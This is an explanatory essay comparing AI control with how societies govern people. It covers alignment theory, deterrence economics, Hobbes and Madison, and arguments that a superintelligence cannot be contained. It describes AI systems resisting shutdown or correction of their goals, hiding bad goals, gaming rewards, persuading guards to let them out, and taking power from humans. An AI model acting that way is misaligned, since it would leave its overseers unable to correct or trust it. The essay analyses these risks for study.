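# Whether humans can control AI, and how that compares with governing people

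## What it means to control an AI system, and why the field centres on it

The AI control problem is how to keep AI systems working toward goals that people choose. Its hardest version concerns a *superintelligence*, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Discussions of the problem often use the term *alignment*, which means the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves intend or value.

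People were trying to control capable, partly independent agents long before computers existed. Employers do it with staff, and voters try to do it with governments, with mixed results. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how far that experience applies to machines.

### What being in control requires

Writers who warn about losing control of AI seldom define control, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and an honest player does not control the lottery, because they cannot win reliably. A goal is any state of the world, or set of states, that someone desires, and it can be as vague as making good art. The definition deliberately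 does not specify a thing to be controlled, because controlling one thing may not be enough to achieve a goal, just as a farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if they cannot cook.

One of their examples is a delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time and at a tolerable cost. It has trucks, drivers and managers to do this. In their view, the company needs four things to be in control.

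The company must be able to set goals and change them. Suppose bad weather closes a road, so a load cannot be delivered by truck today. A company that can drop that goal will send the goods another way, deliver late, or cancel if the alternative costs more than the job is worth. It changes its smaller goals to meet the larger one of staying profitable, though sometimes it has to change the larger goal too.

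Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Someone has to find out where the trucks are and which roads are open, decide what to do, do it, and check what changed. Good decisions need a good model of the roads and of how drivers respond to instructions. Chin and colleagues take this condition from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby. A fault at any point can break the loop. Reports may arrive late, the manager may hesitate, or the new route may reach the driver an hour after she has left.

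Even a sound loop is useless without enough responses. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), called this requirement *requisite variety*. A controller needs at least as many effective responses as there are disturbances to counter. If ten kinds of trouble each call for a different response and the dispatcher has only three, seven will go unanswered. Timing also matters, since a dispatcher who checks the roads once a week will miss most closures. Chin and colleagues separate what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. Ashby's law concerns the second, so spare trucks that a company rule keeps in the garage don't count as responses.

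The remaining requirement is that the parts of the system have roughly compatible goals. Drivers have goals of their own, and most of these, such as learning the guitar in the evenings, don't affect the company. Their goals need to be compatible with the company's only where the two affect each other. The company doesn't steer the vehicles itself, so it sets routes and offers a bonus for reaching a target, in the hope that what suits the driver will suit the company too.

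The last two requirements are in tension. A driver with wide discretion can get round a flooded road without phoning in, but can also use the truck for private errands. A rule strict enough to prevent the errands may also prevent the detour. Chin and colleagues treat this as a general feature of delegation, since enforcing alignment usually narrows what the other party can do. The problem is acute for AI developers because they want systems that can handle situations nobody foresaw.

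Some social theorists doubt that anything as complicated as a society can be controlled. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can perturb such a system but never command it. One reply is that someone who understands how a system behaves, and can shape its conditions until it reliably gives the result they want, has control in an imperfect but useful sense. Control in this sense comes in degrees and is relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for pursuing it and returns yes or no. A delivery company is in control of *g* if it has some *s* available for which the answer is yes. It can control delivery times without controlling how a driver takes a corner, even though the cornering is part of the delivery.

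### Restraint, motive and steering

The phrase "controlling AI" conflates three questions: whether people can restrain a system, whether they can shape its goals, and whether they still decide their own future.

A delivery company can restrain its drivers by fitting speed limiters and taking back the keys. It can also address their motives by hiring careful people and paying them for punctuality. But if software comes to recommend every route, price and contract, and managers can no longer judge the recommendations, the company has largely stopped choosing what it does, even though its trucks still halt on command and its drivers are still loyal.

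*Capability control* means limiting what a system can do, whatever its goals. Developers can run a system on an isolated computer, restrict it to answering questions, or keep an off switch. These measures make the system less useful, and they fail if it finds a gap in them or persuades the people guarding it to let it out, which it may be good at doing. *Motivation selection* means shaping a system's goals so that nobody needs to restrain it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated capability control as at best a supplement to motivation selection. Relying on barriers becomes less attractive as systems become more capable, but barriers are much easier to inspect than motives.

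Here, "wants" is shorthand for behaviour directed at goals. An AI system can want something in this sense without our crediting it with feelings, just as people say that a company wants profit.

Most definitions of AI loss of control concern restraint or motive. Those that Chin and colleagues collect describe human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous system, or systems that actively undermine that oversight. But people can also lose the ability to steer without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The courts cannot deal with all the fakes, which is a failure of requisite variety, though no AI system has rebelled. They also allow for the opposite case, in which humanity keeps what it cares about without directly controlling the AI systems around it. So answering one of the three questions, about restraint,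 motive or steering, does not settle the others.

### From the off switch to the wrong instruction

Early writers thought about restraint first. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Even then, he thought, we should feel greatly humbled as a species. But in another passage from the same year, he wrote that at some stage people would have to expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes that passage in a timeline of early warnings.

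Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics, saw the problem of control in the instructions people give a machine rather than in their ability to switch it off. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warned that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers. In one of his examples, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a machine plays a war game. If the rules for victory differ from what the country really wishes, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom obeys his order to fetch water until the boy nearly drowns.

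The statistician I. J. Good added the idea that machine intelligence could grow rapidly. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit that condition, as Gizmodo points out. They also omit that Good wanted such a machine, and that his paper opens by claiming human survival depends on building one early.

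Bostrom's 2014 book developed these scattered remarks into a long argument. Five years later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that the main difficulty is matching a machine's objectives to human values, rather than intelligence itself. This is close to the problem Wiener illustrated with the broom, but in a much more intelligent machine.

### Why greater intelligence does not settle the matter

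The standard argument against expecting a sufficiently intelligent system to behave well of its own accord rests on two theses that Bostrom (2012) set out and named in *The Superintelligent Will*.

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may have no room for a very complex goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. If the thesis is right, making a system more capable does not by itself make it benevolent, so someone has to work on that separately.

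The main objection is that intelligence and values cannot be separated in this way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish, so what a creature learns depends on what it needs. It adds that decision theory assumes a clean separation between knowledge and preference from the outset. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a different argument, distinguishing instrumental intelligence from a general intelligence that also reflects on its final goals.

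Bostrom replies that even if there are objective moral facts, and even if anyone who fully grasps them is motivated by them, a system could still plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. In his later book, according to the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), he also appeals to the possibility of final goals so stable and overwhelming that nothing dislodges them. Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) adds that instrumental intelligence is by definition what achieves goals, so a machine whose goal is to make paperclips needs no other kind.

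The orthogonality thesis counts against the view that intelligence guarantees goodness, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting which goals AI systems will have. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a weak reading, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, from a strong reading, that almost any pairing is possible in every environment. It offers counterexamples only to the strong reading. The weak reading leaves open which pairings developers will produce. Bostrom himself notes that a logically possible combination may be hard to build, including the combination of high intelligence and respect for humans.

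The *instrumental convergence thesis* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A truck driver, for example, needs fuel, a working engine and the keys, whatever the cargo. Bostrom credits the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro. His own list of these intermediate goals covers self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources. A system that is switched off cannot finish its task, so nearly any task that extends into the future gives it some reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has no fear of death. A modest goal may not help much. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as doing so doesn't interfere with anything else it values. Goal preservation is a particular problem for human control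 because it gives a system a reason to resist having a bad goal corrected.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would serve many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the far stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds no argument that establishes this.

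The best available reply, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is a partial one. It answers an earlier version of Thorstad's critique with a formal model in which an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events toward a final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the option with the highest average value by its own scale. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals treats that scale as a random draw that favours no outcome in advance. On these assumptions, power is a convergent goal. But Tarsney also proves that in many situations nobody can rank the options by power without knowing something about the agent's final goals, and the thesis yields no prediction in those cases. It is more predictive when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

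The model does not establish whether total ignorance is the right starting point. Thorstad's scruples are part of his goals, and developers try to instil something like them in AI systems. Tarsney says he is unsure how hard it will be to do this reliably. Much therefore depends on how systems acquire their goals.

### How a present-day model comes by its goals

Developers shape the goals of present-day language models through training rather than writing them by hand. They start with a neural network, in effect a huge formula with billions or more adjustable numbers. The network predicts each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, and after every guess an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, kind or vile. Developers then train it further on examples of the conduct they want, and let it attempt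 tasks while the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score well. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Some developers also describe in writing the character they want the model to have, but that document shapes the model's dispositions largely through the same kind of training. The finished model is stored as numbers, so an engineer cannot open the file and find a line about honesty to read or correct.

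If the delivery company pays its drivers for each parcel scanned as delivered, some will learn to scan parcels without delivering them. Thorstad describes the AI equivalent, *reward mis-specification*, in which training rewards a stand-in for what people care about. One system, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Goals can also *misgeneralise* in new surroundings. Another system learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it somewhere full of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

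Thorstad doubts that such failures scale up to catastrophe, since many of the examples involve very simple systems. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to run its trials. Thorstad put that plan to GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The refusal is decent evidence that a language model understands what people mean by an instruction, but weak evidence of how it would act. A model can describe the right action without taking it, and Thorstad grants that a system with bad goals might have an incentive to hide them.

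Developers can therefore neither write a system's motives in directly nor read them off reliably afterwards, and people disagree about what follows from this. Some think no method can control a superintelligence. Others think engineers can make machines more controllable than people by building in *corrigibility*, a disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown even when a system's current goals give it reason to resist. A third group would govern AI systems much as societies govern people and firms, through contracts, law and rights. Others expect no revolt but fear that people will gradually lose influence as AI takes over the work and decisions that used to depend on them. A few welcome this and argue that authority should pass to AI. Some think the main danger is the people who control AI, which may obey them completely.

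## How societies control people

Societies layer several methods of control because each one fails on some people. For example, a delivery driver who could steal a parcel usually doesn't. Her parents taught her that theft is wrong, her colleagues would think less of her, and she wants to keep her wages. The depot scans every parcel, and the police can arrest thieves. If the police take bribes, a court or a newspaper may expose them. All these methods rely on facts about human beings that are easy to overlook because they are true of nearly everyone.

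### Upbringing, reputation and pay

Upbringing is the human counterpart of motivation selection. A driver who thinks theft is wrong will leave the parcel alone even when nobody is watching, so this method needs little supervision once it has worked. But parents start with a child who already resembles them. Children depend on adults for years, copy them, and can feel shame and sympathy. Even with these advantages, upbringing sometimes fails.

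Reputation works on adults who want others to think well of them. It also depends on neighbours remembering what someone did, and on that person being unable to take on a new identity easily. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin notes that the informal consequences of an arrest, such as the censure of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing, may far exceed the legal penalty. These consequences do little to deter someone who has no standing to lose or is about to leave town.

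Employers can control people through pay only if they can withhold it and the people want what money buys and cannot get it more easily some other way. A driver with rich parents or a better job offer is harder to control through her wages.

### Delegation and surveillance

Pay is subject to what economists call the *principal-agent problem*. A principal, here the company, delegates a task to an agent, here the driver, who has information the principal lacks. Before hiring her, the company cannot tell whether she is careful or only interviews well. Afterwards, it cannot see whether she was late because of a closed road or a long lunch. The problem comes from the combination of hidden information and conflicting interests. If the two wanted the same things, hidden information would do little harm, and if the company could see everything, it could manage the conflict.

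Paying by results helps, but results depend partly on luck. If the company pays only for parcels delivered on time, the driver loses income in a week of snow, so she will want higher average pay to accept that risk. A fixed wage protects her from the snow but gives her less reason to hurry. Most contracts are a compromise between the two, and the agent usually still gains something at the principal's expense because the principal cannot monitor the agent perfectly. Economists call this gain *agency rent*. Voters have the same problem with politicians, and shareholders with managers.

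Surveillance narrows the gap in information, but only if conduct leaves traces that the watcher can understand. A depot manager can read a map of where a truck went, but a patient who watched a film of her own operation would learn little about whether the surgeon had done it well. Surveillance also depends on people acting slowly enough, and in small enough numbers, for someone to review what they do.

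### When punishment deters

Laws punish the offences that surveillance detects. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of this in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*. He assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in another way. On this view, criminals may have the same motives as other people but stand to gain or lose different amounts.

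Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of detection and punishment, and *F* the penalty in money terms. Suppose the cheat keeps the gain even if caught, and cares only about the average outcome. Cheating then pays when

*g* > *p* × *F*.

If cheating brings a gain of 100 (*g*) and the penalty for being caught is 400 (*F*), cheating breaks even when the authorities detect 25% of cheats, which is *g* divided by *F*. At a detection rate of 20%, the expected penalty is 80, so cheating still brings in 20 on average. At 30%, the expected penalty is 120, so cheating loses 20 on average.

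Becker's own formula allows for attitudes to risk. He writes the expected utility of an offence as *p* × *U*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*), where *Y* is the income from the offence, including any thrill, and *U* measures how much the person values an outcome. The simple condition is the special case in which every extra unit of money is worth the same to the offender.

Becker shows that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very harshly. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 has the same expected cost to an offender as a 25% chance of losing 400, and catching people is expensive.

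The evidence on crime counts against this policy. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. He cites a study of Project Exile, a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that exposed felons who committed gun crimes to much longer federal sentences. The study found no apparent deterrent effect. A careful study in Florida found that any drop in offending at 18, when young people move to the harsher adult courts, was too small to distinguish from zero. California's "three strikes" law did somewhat better. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two convictions that counted as strikes than in a similar group with only one, but the cost of imprisoning someone for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit.

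Short, near-certain penalties seem to work. In a randomised trial that Nagin describes, the imminent threat of jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines, even when the stay would be brief. He infers that lengthening a sentence has diminishing returns, so adding a year to an already long one achieves little. NSI (2024), a research company, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, because people may reasonably want to get an unpleasant punishment over with.

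Becker and Nagin explain the importance of certainty differently. In Becker's model, it implies that offenders like risk. Nagin points to reputation, because an arrest can damage someone's standing whatever the court decides later. The condition for deterrence then becomes *g* < *p* × (*F* + *R*), where *R* is the loss of standing. In the example above, if *R* is 150 and the detection rate is 20%, the expected loss is 110, and the penalty that failed before now deters. Nagin's explanation seems more useful here because it shows how much the law depends on people's wish for esteem.

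People also have to perceive the chance of detection for it to deter them. *Arrested Development*, a paper on how people perceive the risk of punishment, reports that several studies found no relation between the actual risk and the risk people believed they faced. It also criticizes review articles by Apel and Nagin for dismissing these results. If the results are right, *p* in the formula is a belief, and a police force could double its detection rate without deterring anyone who hadn't noticed the increase.

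No society tries to deter every offence. Becker asks how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished, since police, courts and prisons cost money. In 1965, public spending on police, prosecution and courts in the United States exceeded $3 billion. Past some point, preventing one more theft costs more than the theft itself. This reasoning is sensible for theft because a society survives each one and can adjust its policy afterwards, but it would be a poor guide to an offence that nobody could recover from.

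### Force, and why nobody is safe alone

Fines and contracts ultimately rest on force, because someone has to collect from people who refuse to pay. Prison can work even on people whom the threat of it did not deter, because it keeps them physically away from everyone else for the length of the sentence. Nagin calls this effect incapacitation. It depends on a prisoner having only one body, which cannot be in two places at once. Prison also hurts because it takes up part of a limited life. Becker measures the cost of a sentence to the prisoner by the earnings and freedom it takes away.

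Force raises the question of who is strong enough to use it on everyone else. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes starts his answer from the premise that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination, or by confederacy with others". He thinks people's minds are even more equal, because practical judgment comes from experience and everyone gets experience at the same rate. He makes an exception for science, which he says very few people have.

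Rough equality makes life without a government dangerous. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so when two want the same thing, neither has an obvious reason to give way. Each also knows that the other might attack, which makes it reasonable to strike first. Hobbes names rivalry, distrust and the desire for reputation as the main causes of quarrel. Under these conditions there is little farming or trade, because nobody can count on keeping what they gain. He reminds readers who doubt this picture of human nature that they lock their doors at night and their chests even at home, although laws and officers exist to protect them.

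Fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life incline people toward peace, but promises alone don't secure it. In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes argues that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Anyone who keeps a promise while others break theirs becomes an easy victim. People therefore have to all agree with one another to give their strength to one person or assembly, which can then frighten everyone into keeping the peace. This *sovereign*'s power consists of other people's obedience, so it needs no unusual strength of its own. Civilians who command an army rely on something similar.

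Hobbes's argument depends on people being roughly equal in strength, for two reasons. If one person were strong enough to be safe alone, even while asleep, that person would have no reason to give up any power. And if one person could defeat all the others together, then even by pooling their strength, the others could not create a sovereign able to restrain that person. Hobbes says that the number of people needed for security depends on the strength of the enemy they fear. Without rough equality, there can still be a sovereign, but it will be the stronger party. Hobbes describes a second kind of commonwealth, in which a conqueror gains obedience by sparing the lives of the defeated.

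Hobbes also argues that bees and ants can live together without government because what is good for each of them is also good for the group. They don't compete for honour, and they lack the language that lets people make evil look good. A group whose members wanted the same things would not need a sovereign. He thought humans could not be such a group, so he relied on fear.

### Controlling the controllers

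A sovereign strong enough to control everyone can also abuse everyone. In *The Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison argues that a government run by people over people must be able to control the governed and must also control itself. Neither would be necessary, he writes, if people were angels. He considers elections the main safeguard against abuse by the government, but says experience has shown the need for "auxiliary precautions" as well.

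Madison would divide power so that officials have both the means and the motive to resist one another. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he writes. A senator who cares about her own importance will defend the Senate's powers against a president who tries to take them, whether or not she cares about liberty. Madison says this works only if each department is able to act independently. Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of other departments, and should not depend on those departments for their pay. If the legislature can cut a judge's salary, the judge is independent only in name. Madison allows an exception for choosing judges, because the job needs special qualifications and permanent tenure soon frees judges from any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

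In a republic the legislature naturally dominates the other branches, so Madison would split it into two chambers, chosen in different ways and as little connected as possible. He thinks the executive needs strengthening, but doubts that an absolute veto would be safe or sufficient. A timid president might not use it when it mattered, and a treacherous one might abuse it. The American system also divides power between the states and the federal government.

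Dividing government into separate departments does little to stop a majority of citizens from oppressing the rest. One remedy is an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary king, but Madison warns that it might side with the majority or turn against both groups. He prefers a large republic with so many interests and sects that an unjust majority would be hard to assemble. If a state as small as Rhode Island were left to itself, he expects that its factions would misrule so badly that they would soon call for an independent authority themselves.

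This scheme doesn't require officials to have good character, but they do have to want power or esteem that their office can give them. They also have to gain more by guarding that office than by making a deal with the people they are supposed to check.

### Where control fails among equals

Corruption is one such deal. Suppose an inspector catches the driver from the earlier example, who now faces a penalty of 400. She would pay him up to 400 to keep quiet. If taking a bribe carries a 10% chance of losing a job worth 2,000 more to him than his next-best option, his expected loss is 200. Any bribe between 200 and 400 leaves them both better off. A harsher penalty for the driver makes the problem worse, because she would pay a larger bribe to avoid it. The state can watch the inspector more closely, or give him more to lose by paying him well above his next-best option, and this extra pay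 is a kind of agency rent. But closer watching takes another inspector, who may also take bribes.

Regulators can fail without anyone taking a bribe. An agency that oversees trucking firms may depend on them for information, hire from them, and later lose staff to them. The firms gain a great deal from a lax rule, so they send lawyers to argue for it. The millions of people who share the roads each lose only a little, and hardly any of them turn up to argue against it. Over time, the agency's staff may come to see the industry's interests as the public's, which economists call *regulatory capture*. The deterrence condition is little help here, because there may be no offence to detect.

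Rough equality between people does not prevent tyranny, which is the worst case. A tyrant is as vulnerable in sleep as anyone else, and the subjects together are far stronger. But each subject has to decide whether to act first without knowing who will follow, and the first to act may die. A tyrant who controls the courts, the army and the news can keep people from finding out how many others would join them. Hobbes's "confederacy" is then possible in principle but very hard to organise. Whether people can use the chance that equality gives them to control their rulers therefore depends on institutions.

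### Controlling a tool and controlling a person

Controlling people also has moral limits that controlling a truck does not. In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm points out that writers on AI tend to treat control as good and its loss as bad. Control over tools is usually good because it keeps people safe and gets things done. Self-control may be good in itself, as part of virtue or personal autonomy. But controlling another mature person, who is one's moral equal, is bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case. Nyholm makes an exception for children, over whom some control can be good.

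Nyholm also treats control as a matter of degree. A person has the most control over something when it follows their wishes and they can understand, monitor, redirect and stop it in a wide range of circumstances. It is reasonable to want that much control over a truck, but it would be deeply wrong to want it over the driver.

His claim is too broad if it covers every kind of control over adults. Employers direct their staff and generals command soldiers, usually without wronging them. This is acceptable partly because the control is limited to a role. A company may tell its driver which road to take, but not what to believe or whom to marry. Most of the methods in this section also leave people to make their own choices, and change only their reasons for choosing. No decent employer would rewrite a driver's motives directly, even if it could.

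Nyholm argues that if an AI system were a person, losing control of it might be dangerous, but keeping control of it might be wrong. He doubts that robots will ever have the kind of minds that would make them persons, though other philosophers take the possibility seriously. Even so, he thinks there is something distasteful about wanting complete control over a machine that looks and acts human, because of what it symbolises. He would prefer AI systems that people can regard as extensions of their own agency, so that controlling them is a form of self-control. If a system fits that description, developers may do things to it that no employer could do to a driver, so how much they may do depends partly on what kind of thing the system is.

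### The conditions these methods depend on

Before carrying any of these methods over from people to AI systems, one would want to know how far the following conditions still hold:

- The one under control starts out with motives that others can recognise and shape, such as sympathy and shame.
- It wants esteem, and has a lasting identity to which a reputation can attach.
- It has something to lose that others can take away, such as income, freedom or part of a limited life.
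- It has a single body, so that locking it up stops what it is doing.
- Others can detect its misconduct often enough, understand what they find, and respond in time.
- It knows roughly what risk it runs, and takes that risk into account.
- It is not so strong that everyone else together could not restrain it.
- Those who check it have interests of their own, and gain more by checking than by colluding.
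- Its failures are small enough for society to survive them and learn from them.

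## The view that a superintelligence cannot be controlled

A superintelligence might meet few of the conditions that let societies control people. It could run many copies of itself, act faster than anyone could review, and be stronger than everyone else combined. Some writers conclude that nobody could control it, but their claims differ. Some offer a mathematical proof. Others argue that anything far faster and more capable than people will end up with the power, whatever its makers intended. Others claim only that developers will lose control if they build a superintelligence with today's methods. A proof would be a reason never to build one, but the failure of today's methods might only be a reason to wait for better ones.

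### The proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues gave the best-known proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), published as a journal article in 2021. They assume, as a large concession to their opponents, that people could write, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of strategies for preventing harm. They then ask whether people could be sure of containing the system. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise.

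The proof builds on a result about the *halting problem* that Turing published in the 1930s. Some programs finish and others run forever. Running a program can show that it finishes, but a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict whether a program will finish for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

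Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would solve this unsolvable problem:

1. Suppose a checker exists that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful.
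3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if *T* finishes. So it harms people if *T* halts, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, *T* halts. If the answer is no, *T* never halts.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

If a delivery company orders a driver to finish a long calculation and then ram the depot gate, nobody can tell whether the gate is safe without knowing whether the calculation ever ends.

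The proof so far is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could carry out any computation, might receive any input, and could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

The proof is valid, but it rules out less than its title suggests. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who also believes that full control is impossible, concedes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that it holds "only for arbitrary programs". The proof concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program, but developers only have to be right about the program they run, and they can design it to be easy to check. For example, a program that prints the number 4 and stops is clearly harmless.

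Alfonseca and colleagues use *busy beavers* to show how hard the problem is, but the example also shows the limits of their result. Among simple programs of a given size that eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers, but people have settled every case among programs with five internal states. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the record holder of that size was a busy beaver, because about 40 rival programs had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online group of volunteers, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that it was, and a computer checked the proof.

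Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. Engineers can already prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a superintelligence would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This may be right, but it is a prediction about which systems will be useful, and the theorem doesn't support it. A computer whose only output is a single lamp can run any program but can't ram a gate. Such a machine would be safe but nearly worthless, so the open question is how much usefulness people would have to give up for safety.

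A checker can also block any program that it can't prove safe within a set time, such as an hour. If its proofs are sound, it will never let a harmful program through, though it will block many harmless ones. It fails the paper's definition of containment only because that definition also requires harmless programs to run.

Verification also faces a practical obstacle because nobody knows how to define harm precisely enough for a computer to check, or how to model the world in which the harm would happen. The proof sets this obstacle aside by assuming that people have a perfect account of harm.

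The theorem also applies to people. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. So no procedure could predict, for every possible set of instructions, whether a clerk following them would cause harm, yet societies manage clerks without one. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people get by without guarantees, and give the example that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical safety would extend to a superintelligence, but say that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

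### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, goes beyond this theorem. He points out that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, even in principle, and says that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control the easier cases. He agrees that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

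To show what control might mean, he imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under *explicit control*, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under *implicit control*, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder.
- Under *aligned control*, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated control*, it doesn't wait for an order. It takes the passenger to the gym because it thinks the exercise would do them good.

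At each step, the car takes over more of the decision from the passenger. Yampolskiy thinks none of these options is good. People give contradictory, careless and sometimes malicious orders, so an obedient machine is unsafe. A machine that ignores bad orders may be safe, but then people depend on it to act in their interest. He also thinks merging humans with machines would help only for a while, because the human brain would slow the combination down and eventually be left out.

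This dilemma is weaker than it looks because control comes in degrees. A taxi passenger relies on the driver's judgment about where to pull over, but can still say "no, here" and get out. Aligned control with a working veto would similarly combine some of the safety of the AI's good judgment with some of the authority to give it orders. This would not satisfy Yampolskiy, who says that where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". But a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster is much better than a one-in-ten chance, and no course of action brings the risk to zero. His argument that people may get only one attempt at the hardest case is stronger, since engineers usually make things safe by learning from repeated failures.

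The undecidability result is a proof, with the limits described above, but other parts of his case are not. He reproduces a "theorem" from an earlier discussion that nobody can control every advanced AI everywhere, because someone could copy a safe system, remove its protections and release it. Its premises are predictions about what people will do and whether others will be able to stop them, so it is an argument about law enforcement. His survey also draws an analogy with tigers, which humans control by being smarter, not stronger. The analogy leaves out that humans design AI systems, whereas tigers had no part in designing humans.

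The lack of a proof that the control problem is solvable doesn't settle the question either. Yampolskiy himself finds that neither camp in the literature he reviews has offered rigorous proof. Banks rely on ciphers that nobody has proved unbreakable. But a bank can survive a broken cipher, so Yampolskiy is right to ask for more evidence when we might not recover from a mistake.

### Faster and more capable than its owners

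Physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, bases his argument on the gap in ability between humans and a superintelligence. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency.

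A truck gives its owner more power because it does only what the driver makes it do. Aguirre expects AI systems to become less like trucks as they grow more intelligent, general and autonomous. He expects people to hand decisions to them, and the systems to gain the power that goes with those decisions. In his view, the first company or country to build a superintelligence would not possess it for long, which makes the race to build one self-defeating.

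His main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. If she sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass at work. She can lose control without anyone rebelling. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, retells the story in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025) and finds the analogy quite persuasive. In Clark's version, the staff find well-meaning ways to work around her because the company cannot function if every decision waits for her.

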